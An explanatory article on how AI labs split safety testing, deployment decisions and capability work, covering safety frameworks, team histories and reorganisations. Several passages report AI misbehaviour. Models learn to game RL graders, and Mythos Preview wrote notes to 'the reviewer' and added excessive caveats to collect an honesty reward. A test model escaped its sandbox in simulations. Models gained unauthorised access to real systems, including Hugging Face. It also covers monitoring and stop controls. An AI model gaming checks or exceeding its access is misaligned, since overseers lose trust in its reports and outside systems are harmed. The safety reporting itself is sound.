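# How AI labs divide safety research, deployment decisions and capability engineering

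## What are the three kinds of work, and why might a lab keep them apart?

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Their staff do three kinds of work on the same models. Capability engineering means training a model and building the systems around it to make it perform better. Safety research means measuring, understanding and reducing the harm the model could do. Deployment judgement means deciding whether anyone may use the model, who may use it, and with what protections. At a very small company, one person might do all of this. The large labs have teams and committees for much of it, though each lab divides the work differently and they have changed the divisions more than once.

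| | Question | Output | Done well when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability engineering | How can the model do more, or do it at lower cost? | A trained model and the tools around it | Performance rises reliably for the money and computing time spent |
| Safety research | What harm could the model do, and what would reduce it? | Test results, explanations of behaviour, protections | The findings survive a determined attempt to prove them wrong |
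| Deployment judgement | May these people use this model, for this purpose, under these conditions? | A decision, with reasons and conditions | The decision takes account of what nobody knows yet, and someone reopens it when the facts change |

Safety research includes quite different kinds of work. In evaluation science, researchers design, run and interpret tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. This work is close to capability engineering, because a model that does what people ask is also a better product.

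Most large labs have published safety frameworks, policies that set out in advance how test results should affect decisions and link dangerous capabilities to required protections. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed twelve developers with such policies in an edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

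A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are protections against misuse or harmful model behaviour, such as refusals, monitoring and access limits. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new way for such harm to occur, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too. When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

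### One model, from first training to release

Suppose a lab starts work on a model called M. In initial training, M learns to predict the next piece of text or code in a very large collection of data. Capability engineers do most of the work at this stage, choosing the data, the size of the model and the computing budget. But someone must already have judged how tightly to guard M's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could copy them. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs suitable security during development as well as safeguards at release.

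In later training, M learns through reinforcement learning (RL). It attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and the process strengthens whatever scored well. RL can make M a much better programmer, but it can also teach M to cheat, since a grader may give full marks to an attempt that only fooled the test. Capability engineers want to fix this because a cheating model writes bad software, and alignment researchers want to fix it because the habit may spread, so it is hard to say which team is responsible for a grader. The RL guidelines that OpenAI issued in September 2026 address both concerns together. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends cleaning the training tasks, penalising attempts to exploit them, and hiding the model's written reasoning from the graders so that training does not teach the model to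 evade monitoring of that reasoning.

Testing comes next, although in practice labs test throughout. Evaluation scientists try to find out what M can do at its best. This takes elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance on a test. Weak elicitation makes M look safer than it is. OpenAI records the results in two documents, described in its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers the protections and the evidence that they work.

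The lab's own staff often begin using M for real work before any customer sees it. This stage, called internal deployment, is easy to overlook because there is no launch. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's practices in November 2026, describes how the risk rises at this point because employees can let a model reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages and requires a safety review before a model advances. During research, the company relies heavily on sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, because it is less sure of the model's alignment. As the model gains access, the company has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls, so a mistaken finding about M's alignment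 matters more at each stage.

When a lab releases M, it makes further deployment judgements about who gets which version and with what limits. Engineers may keep training M after release, which may change what it can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, gives such a change as one reason to redo its risk assessment for models under EU law.

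### Why a test result does not settle a release

Suppose M's evaluation scientists test it on 100 hacking exercises. They decided beforehand that a score of 60 would be a sign that M may have reached the High threshold for cyberattacks. M scores 57.

Another two weeks of elicitation with better tools might raise M's score to 65, so its current score doesn't prove that it falls short. This is why OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Even a score of 65 wouldn't prove that M could attack real networks, where defenders respond and targets differ, because the exercises are only proxies for such attacks. OpenAI accepts that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that reaching the preset score on them does not prove that it has. The company therefore adds other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model,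 and makes what it calls a holistic judgment.

Even if the lab knew for certain whether M had crossed the threshold, it would still have to decide whether and how to release it. It could release M to everyone with monitoring, release it only to vetted security firms, or wait. The right choice depends on things the 100 exercises don't measure: how well the safeguards work, how much a delay would hurt the defenders who want to use M to find flaws in their own software, and how much residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) the lab will accept.

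OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical at that point, but it paused all activities involving the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic had a similar difficulty in February with a different risk, the automation of AI research. It determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessment than it would like. It also published an additional report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The models and risks differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the companies responded differently to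 their doubt, and better measurement alone would not have settled which response either should choose.

### Reasons to keep the work apart

This ambiguity leaves room for conflicts of interest. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Critical finding in cybersecurity means halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. So whoever interprets a borderline score may be deciding whether colleagues can continue with their project. Someone who built the model, or who works for the manager who promised it by autumn, is more likely to favor the reading that lets work continue. They can do this without lying, by finding the reasons for "below the threshold" a little more persuasive than the reasons against.

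Competition adds to the pressure. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had proposed that leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, partly so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. Separate teams inside one lab cannot remove that disadvantage, but at best they can shield the person interpreting the test results from the pressure it creates.

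Another reason to keep them apart is that they need different standards of proof. A capability engineer can reasonably keep a change that helps on average, since a mistake usually just wastes a training run. Someone who vouches for a safeguard has to worry about the one attacker in ten thousand who gets through. The harms that OpenAI's framework addresses start at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is too severe to learn about by trial and error. Some labs are adopting the safety case from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" for RL training and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. People who spend most of their week improving average performance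 may not be the best judges of whether such an argument holds.

Safety testing also needs time. Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy, published in October 2024, disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline because its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation. The company then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This allows more careful testing but makes it less frequent, and a lab can add a lot of capability in six months. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who then led this work at OpenAI, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That may be true for routine tests, but automation helps less with the slow work of interpreting strange results.

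### Reasons to join it up

The same Anthropic review also contains a good argument against keeping the teams apart. Some of the company's tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques: chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, where the tester samples several answers and keeps the best. People who work to improve models' performance use both routinely, so one would expect this kind of mistake from testers who work too separately from the engineers. Anthropic did not blame the omission on the boundaries between its teams, however, and it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

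Keeping safety researchers apart from model development can also bring them in too late. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A safety review at the release stage would have come after the damage. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued along similar lines when the company merged its safety department with research that month. He said the merger was vital to giving safety engineering a say much earlier in decisions about model development, product design and launches, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

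The need for speed also affects how labs divide the work. After the breach, OpenAI widened its automated monitoring of models that use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to safety, security and research staff together. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also built a stop control into the infrastructure that runs its models, and IT之家 reports that it can halt further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. A committee that meets weekly cannot respond that quickly, and building such a control requires detailed knowledge of the infrastructure.

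These arguments are partly about different things. Knowledge, early influence and speed are reasons for safety researchers to work near the engineers, whereas conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to make the deployment decision. The need for protected time is harder to reconcile with working close to the engineers, because a tester who sits with them is the first person they ask for help before a launch.

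### What dividing the work costs

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch gave the classic account of this problem in *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations* (1967). According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, they used questionnaires and interviews with senior executives to compare six industrial companies, looking at the sales, production and research units of each. Each unit dealt with a different part of the outside world: sales with the market, production with technical and economic conditions, and research with science.

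Differentiation is how much a company's units come to differ as each adapts to what it deals with. Integration is getting them to work together despite those differences. Researchers who have adapted well to science tend to think in years and care about being right, while a good sales team thinks about what a customer needs this quarter. These differences make each group better at its job but make it harder for the two to agree. So a company that divides its work to gain expertise also has to get its experts to act together. The companies that did best economically achieved both differentiation and integration.

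A lab that separates the three kinds of work should expect each group to focus on different things. Capability engineers learn within hours or days whether a score went up. Evaluation scientists think about attackers they have never met and about models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. The people who decide on release hear from customers and governments. If each group specialises, the lab will need reports that all of them can understand and people who know more than one kind of work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company who review test results and safeguards, is one way to connect the groups.

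Besides its small size, the 1967 study has an important limit here: it measured success by economic performance. Profits are not a reliable sign that a lab has the balance right. A sales department that misjudges its market soon finds out, but a safety team that misjudges a rare catastrophe may not find out for years, and the company may do very well in the meantime.

### Four senses of "separate"

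When a lab describes its safety work as separate, it may mean any of several things.

The weakest form of separation is to have different people train and test the model. OpenAI's original 2023 framework, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, had a dedicated Preparedness team run tests and write up the results. An advisory group then sent the reports to the company's leaders and its board at the same time, so the board could see the evidence for itself, but the leaders still made the decision.

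Separate budgets matter because safety researchers need the same scarce chips as everyone else. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was increasing the computing resources it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to The Free Press Journal. It also gave safety and alignment work priority in its newly secured research environments. Both steps help, but managers can reverse an increase in a busy month, so it protects safety research less than a guaranteed share would.

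Reporting lines determine who sets a tester's priorities and pay. An independent safety function is a team that checks risk and does not report to the managers whose work it checks. A lab can have separate safety staff without this independence. After OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026, for example, the safety department still existed and had its own interim head, but it now reported to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety.

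The power to decide is the strongest sense, and a lab can divide it. The OpenAI staff who must pause a job when they cannot explain an alert hold a small share of it. A lab may also name a risk owner, the person responsible for keeping a particular risk at an acceptable level, without giving that person the power to stop anything. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, gained the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, but these new powers do not include a veto over a release.

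## How do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers divide the work among teams?

Most developers assign training a model and testing it for danger to different people. Fewer separate the testers from the people who build protections, because a researcher who finds that a model gives dangerous advice is often well placed to help fix it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly named many of their teams, while Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have disclosed much less. The companies reorganise often, so an arrangement from 2024 may no longer hold.

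### Anthropic's safety teams

In May 2024, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Alignment Stress Testing and Finetuning teams built the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science also did the threat modelling that has to come before a test. They worked with outside specialists to determine how someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe and which steps the model would need to help with.

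Finetuning belongs on that list because fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrower set of examples, can elicit a capability, although it is usually done to make the model more useful. People who do it every day should be good at it. Anthropic admitted at the time that there was no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous capability and training the model to have it.

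A partly different group built the protections. Security worked to prevent theft of the model's weights, and Trust and Safety worked to prevent misuse by customers, for example with classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic now calls the work on misuse Safeguards. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, defines Safeguards as preventing dangerous use of its models both through its products and inside the company.

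Alignment Science belonged to both groups. In 2024 it helped decide which capabilities were dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and helped build the tests for them and design the protection. Its more recent work is similarly mixed. In March 2026, posts on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a method for finding kinds of question that reliably make a model behave out of character, and a way to measure how easily someone could tell a simulated audit from real use. Another post that month described an automated agent that helps fix models through safety fine-tuning. Combining the jobs saves time, because people who know how a model fails can go straight to fixing it, but a team may then have to judge whether its own fix worked.

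Anthropic assigned its Alignment Stress Testing team to challenge such judgements, calling it a "second line of defense". When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in 2024, the team wrote a critique of whether the testers had brought out everything the model could do. The critique went to the board with the test results, and Anthropic summarised it for the US Department of Commerce. In 2025 the team also reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage risk, and Anthropic published the review. This suggests that the team can disagree in writing and reach people above the testers. However, the team was also one of the four building tests in 2024, so it was not wholly separate from the work it criticised. Anthropic said then that it might eventually make sense to add an internal audit function.

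### Who the Anthropic teams report to

The Frontier Red Team has moved furthest from model development. It belonged to Anthropic's policy division until March 2026, when the company moved it to the new Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, alongside teams that study AI's social and economic effects. Its findings therefore go to someone whose job is to explain AI's consequences to the public rather than to finish the next model on time, but the team works at a distance from the people who know the model best.

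Jan Leike, who had previously co-led a safety team at OpenAI, led Alignment Science at Anthropic in November 2025, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The article does not name his manager, but it does give some reporting lines on the capability side. Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer, ran the engineering organisation. He and Sam McCandlish, the chief architect, both reported to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, guided the long-term research agenda and oversaw the development of foundational models with other senior technical leaders. In October 2024 he had also become Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out Anthropic's safety framework. The company therefore divided some of these duties among teams, but Kaplan held senior responsibility for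 both model development and the safety framework.

By May 2026 Nick Joseph led pretraining, the initial stage of training, at Anthropic. *Suosnivač OpenAI-ja prešao u Anthropic, dolazi i stručnjak za sigurnost*, a report on the Croatian technology site Bug.hr, describes two appointments that month. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Joseph's group and was due to start a team that would use Claude to speed up pretraining research. Chris Rohlf, who had worked in cybersecurity for more than 20 years, joined to test advanced models for severe threats. A specialist testing team is useful because someone who can train an excellent model may not know how an attacker would use it against a company's network.

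Safeguards also has a research arm, whose head, Mrinank Sharma, left in February 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him as writing that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He was describing the organisation in general terms and, in the quoted passage, did not name a decision that went wrong, so the quotation is little evidence of whether the reporting lines were at fault.

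Another change in 2026 brought product development and deployment decisions closer together. In January Anthropic created Anthropic Labs, an experimental products unit, under Mike Krieger, the former chief product officer, and Ben Mann, a co-founder who had worked on alignment and reducing harm. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) credits the unit with the decision to withhold Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from public release. Krieger and Mann then oversaw its limited rollout to more than 50 organisations. This suggests that a product unit can be cautious, but the same two people were responsible for finding products that customers would want and for restricting Anthropic's most capable model.

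### Who checks the training tasks

At Anthropic, several teams share responsibility for the automated graders used in reinforcement learning (RL). Staff called environment owners build the environments, each of which combines tasks with a way of scoring them. Separate environment quality and monitoring teams look for flaws, and the people who work on alignment training help the RL team improve the environments.

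This arrangement came under strain in early 2026, when Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to decide what to do about each one. Anthropic also discovered that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid for the same reason as OpenAI. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. The quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software while the owners tested and repaired their own environments. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before anyone could train on it. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat.

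Owners therefore do the repairs, which makes sense because they understand the tasks, and someone else decides whether each repair is good enough. The weak point was the human review in between, where Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in training too long. Anthropic has not said whether those reviewers worked for the RL team, the quality team or someone else, so it is hard to tell whether the cause was a conflict of interest or a long queue.

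Capability teams sometimes have to discard work they have already done. In February 2026, Anthropic threw out three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after noticing signs that the model had learned to game its graders. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one, and was adding excessive caveats to collect a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic restarted training from a version saved before this behavior appeared.

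Alignment researchers also depend on the capability teams for training environments. To find out what its quality checks might have prevented, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be vulnerable. In simulations, this model would break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to get a higher score. Neither the original version of the model nor several of Anthropic's public models did so to the same degree. The experiment used a far higher concentration of flawed environments than ordinary training would, so it does not show how much harm a few of them do. Without access to the production environments, the researchers would have had to invent their own, which might not have resembled the real ones.

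### Moving engineers to security

On 31 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Fortune (2026) and the company both date the start of the transfer to April, and most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer. The decision was therefore not a response to the report Anthropic made a month before the disclosure, which described three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing.

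The security team directed the effort, which took priority over other work, including research, when necessary. The team had concluded that Anthropic's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and staff were using so many autonomous agents that the old methods of controlling and monitoring access were no longer suitable. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to join the product engineers working on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Among other changes, the company reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outbound internet traffic by default.

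Observer put Anthropic's staff at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, and The Week's *Anthropic* put it at 5,300 in November 2026. The 150 engineers were therefore between about 3% and 7% of the company, depending on its headcount in April. That is a large number of people to move at once, but it doesn't measure safety research. Reliability and privacy work can be valuable without showing whether a model is dangerous, and product engineers cannot become evaluation scientists in a few weeks.

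Anthropic set strict criteria that each team had to meet before going back. This was the most useful part of the design, because it made it harder for a manager to reclaim people simply because a launch was due. Most of the 150 people still went back, and Anthropic has not said how many stayed. A temporary transfer can clear a backlog of repairs, but someone still has to maintain the defences afterwards.

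The effort concentrated on Anthropic's own infrastructure and its employees' use of agents. Anthropic later said that it had also overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, which is where the July incidents happened. An outside tester had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. Evaluation scientists and security staff could each reasonably have thought the other group was responsible for the security of a contractor's computers, though Anthropic has not said that this is how the gap arose. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and it wants someone to monitor the run in real time.

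Anthropic made another transfer in the autumn, this time mainly of people who build models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), Barkha Mathur's report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, says the company had moved dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were following them at the end of November. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January.

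Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced these steps in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He presents Anthropic's recent measures as first steps towards following the legislation he proposes there. According to Mathur, he said no incident had prompted the delay. The autumn transfer bears more directly on the balance between capability and safety than the April one, because it took people away from training and postponed the work they would have done. If the company had kept the November date, fewer engineers would have had to meet the same deadline, and managers would soon have wanted the transferred staff back.

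### Google DeepMind's teams and councils

At Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan led both testing and safety training, according to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), which she wrote with Rohin Shah and Seb Farquhar. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Dragan's organisation, AI Safety and Alignment, included a Frontier Safety group, which developed and ran tests for dangerous capabilities, and an AGI Alignment group, which worked on problems such as understanding a model's internal workings and supervising models that know more than their supervisors. It also included Gemini Safety, which trained the current Gemini models to behave safely.

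When the people who find a problem and the people who fix it share a leader, it is easy to turn a finding into a fix, but the leader also has an interest in reporting that the fix worked. Google DeepMind has used a separate group to address part of this problem. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes two kinds of safety test. Development evaluations helped the model's builders improve it during training. A group outside the model development team ran assurance evaluations at important milestones, kept its test data from the developers and passed back only general findings.

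Suppose an assurance test contains 500 requests for dangerous help and the model answers 40 of them. If the developers saw those 40 requests, they could train the model to refuse exactly those and score very well next time, even if the model still answered similar requests worded differently. If the testers instead say only that the model is weak on, say, questions about poisons, the developers have to fix the broader problem. But a general finding is harder to act on, and developers may spend days trying to reproduce a failure that the testers could have shown them in a minute.

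Google DeepMind also has two advisory councils, which it described in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025). The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Its co-chairs in April 2025 were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the senior director of responsibility, neither of whom had the job of training Gemini. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures. Legg was also the executive sponsor of the AGI safety and alignment team in 2024, so he knew its research well but could not check it as an outsider.

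In April 2024 Google also moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models, and sent other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety department. Six months later it moved the Gemini app team to Google DeepMind too. Google DeepMind then included the people who trained the model, many of those who tested it, and those who turned it into a consumer product.

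### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Emman Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used for its Phi-3 models. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which was separate from the Phi-3 developers, looked for ways to make the model produce harmful answers. The developers then prepared new training data aimed at those failures, trained the model again and returned it to the red team for another round. This separates finding faults from fixing them while still giving the developers quick, detailed feedback. But after several rounds the red team has helped to shape the model, so its last report is not completely independent. The paper also covers small models, and Microsoft may organise the work differently for larger ones.

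In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) expects people from several disciplines to take part, but it describes the stages of planning, evaluation, mitigation and decision more than the teams involved. In June 2025, Meta gathered its main AI groups in Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. Wang led model development, but an outsider can't infer from that who ran the dangerous-capability tests or whether those people reported to him.

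xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also said more about responsibilities than about teams. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) it stated that it intended to name risk owners for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. A named owner makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is handling a risk. However, the owner of cyber risk might be a full-time specialist with a staff of ten or an engineer with a training run to finish, and those would be very different arrangements.

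The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) groups contributors under research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, with no heading for safety. This suggests that DeepSeek did not treat safety as a separate function when it described who had built V3. It does not prove that nobody tested the model for danger, since safety researchers could appear under research and engineering. DeepSeek also published safety test results for a later model, R1, in 2025.

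### The arrangements compared

| Developer and period | Who tests | Who mitigates | Who trains | Does the testing team's head also answer for capability goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024–2026 | Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, Alignment Stress Testing, Finetuning | Safeguards, Security, Alignment Science | Pretraining under Nick Joseph, with RL and fine-tuning teams | Apparently not for the Frontier Red Team; unclear for Alignment Science |
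| Google DeepMind, 2023–2025 | Frontier Safety, and a separate group for assurance evaluations | Gemini Safety | Gemini development teams | Unclear; Dragan led both Frontier Safety and Gemini Safety in 2024 |
| Microsoft (Phi-3), 2024 | AI Red Team, with further tests by the developers | Phi-3 developers | Phi-3 developers | Apparently not for the AI Red Team |
| Meta, 2025 | Team not named | Team not named | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Unclear |
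| xAI, 2025 | Team not named | Planned risk owners | Team not named | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | No separate heading | No separate heading | Research and engineering | Unclear |

The last column has the least evidence, although it may matter most for conflicts of interest. Outsiders who learn from an organisation chart that the heads of testing and training have different managers still don't know whether the head of testing's bonus depends on a launch date, or whether both managers share a boss who cares mainly about the next model. OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026 is unusual partly because outsiders know who the head of safety reports to.

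Staff numbers show only a little about how developers divide the work. In May 2024 about 8% of Anthropic's employees worked in areas close to security, but The Week's figure of 5,300 employees for November 2026 isn't broken down by function. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it nearly doubled, but the company didn't give a headcount. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), Microsoft counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. That total covers matters such as fairness and privacy across a very large range of products, so its share of Microsoft's workforce can't be meaningfully compared with Anthropic's 8%.

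None of these documents gives the share of computing power that a company uses for safety research. That share would be hard to define because alignment and capability engineering overlap, but even a rough figure would be informative. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 flawed environments required training a large model that the company never meant to sell, and a safety team with plenty of staff but few chips could not have done it.

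## Why did OpenAI move its safety teams into its research organisation?

OpenAI says it moved its safety teams into research so they could influence models during development. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave this reason in July 2026, when he placed the teams under Mia Glaese. Her title became vice president of research and safety. Critics saw the merger as the latest in a series of safety team closures that had begun two years earlier, and expected it to make it harder for safety staff to delay a product.

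### The teams OpenAI created and closed

In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work roughly by how advanced the models were. Safety Systems dealt with the models people were already using. Preparedness, under the MIT professor Aleksander Madry, tested the newest models for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Superalignment worked on the more distant problem of controlling AI that is more capable than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led that team with Jan Leike.

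The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Leike left OpenAI hours after Sutskever, as Hetzner reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (2024), and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI then changed the head of Preparedness twice in under a year without announcing it. In July 2024 it moved Madry to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in early 2025 to become, in his words, an "intern" on a team building healthcare applications. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that several teams now shared the preparedness work, some focusing on capabilities and others on evaluations or safeguards.

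OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how the company and society should prepare for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. He said OpenAI had put increasingly tight limits on what he could publish (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He also thought people would take his warnings more seriously if he no longer worked in the industry. The team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest of the staff went to other teams.

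OpenAI created Mission Alignment in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam and closed it in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became "chief futurist". The team's purpose was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Seven people doing that could not have replaced Superalignment, which was a research team, though some press accounts describe Mission Alignment as its successor. In February 2026 OpenAI also filled the vacant post of Head of Preparedness by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

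Press reports in March 2026 said that OpenAI had put safety under its research organisation and security under infrastructure. If they were right, the July merger was a second step that changed who managed the safety teams within research. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* also describes the July merger as the second such move in less than two years, but does not date the first.

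Wired reported the July change on the 10th. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. Gizmodo noted that Achiam had resigned a few days earlier. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left in July.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, for use over four years. OpenAI keeps buying chips, and if its total computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

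The team apparently did not get even the narrower amount. According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that Superalignment never received the computing power it was promised. Leike said when he left that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Neither account includes figures, so outsiders can't tell whether managers refused the team's requests, met them late or calculated the 20% differently. OpenAI also closed the team about ten months into the four years, before it could claim the rest.

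This is weak evidence about the amount but useful evidence about separation. Superalignment had its own name, a public promise and the company's chief scientist as co-leader, yet it still seems to have had to ask others for chips. A separate team controls its resources only if whoever allocates them will turn down other projects to keep the promise. Stating what total the share applied to and reporting the team's use each year would also help.

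### Chen's argument and the objections to it

Involving safety staff earlier, as Chen wanted, helps most with problems that are hard to fix late. Suppose a team reviews a model in May, a month before its release, and finds that it hides its mistakes. The company can still delay the launch or add monitoring, but it may be too late to fix the cause. If the team had helped plan the training in January, it could have changed the rewards that taught the model to do this.

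Chen also pointed to faster training and shorter release cycles. If a company releases one model a year, a six-week final review takes up about an eighth of the time between releases. If it releases one every three months, the same review takes up nearly half. Managers will then press the reviewers to finish sooner, so it makes sense to do as much of the checking as possible during training.

The main objection is that safety teams inside research are less able to delay or block a product. Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. If Jain wanted three more weeks of testing and the researchers wanted to go ahead, Glaese could decide before anyone outside the research organisation heard of the disagreement. A head of safety who reported directly to the chief executive could at least make the case to someone who wasn't also managing the research. However, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group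 and its board's safety committee can still review decisions, so Glaese's decision may not be final.

This objection assumes that the separate teams had leverage to lose, but the evidence for that is weak. In 2024, when the teams were more separate, OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch, according to people who spoke to Fortune. Meyer recalls that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. So safety staff could get a dispute heard by a senior executive, but they still had little time to test GPT-4o.

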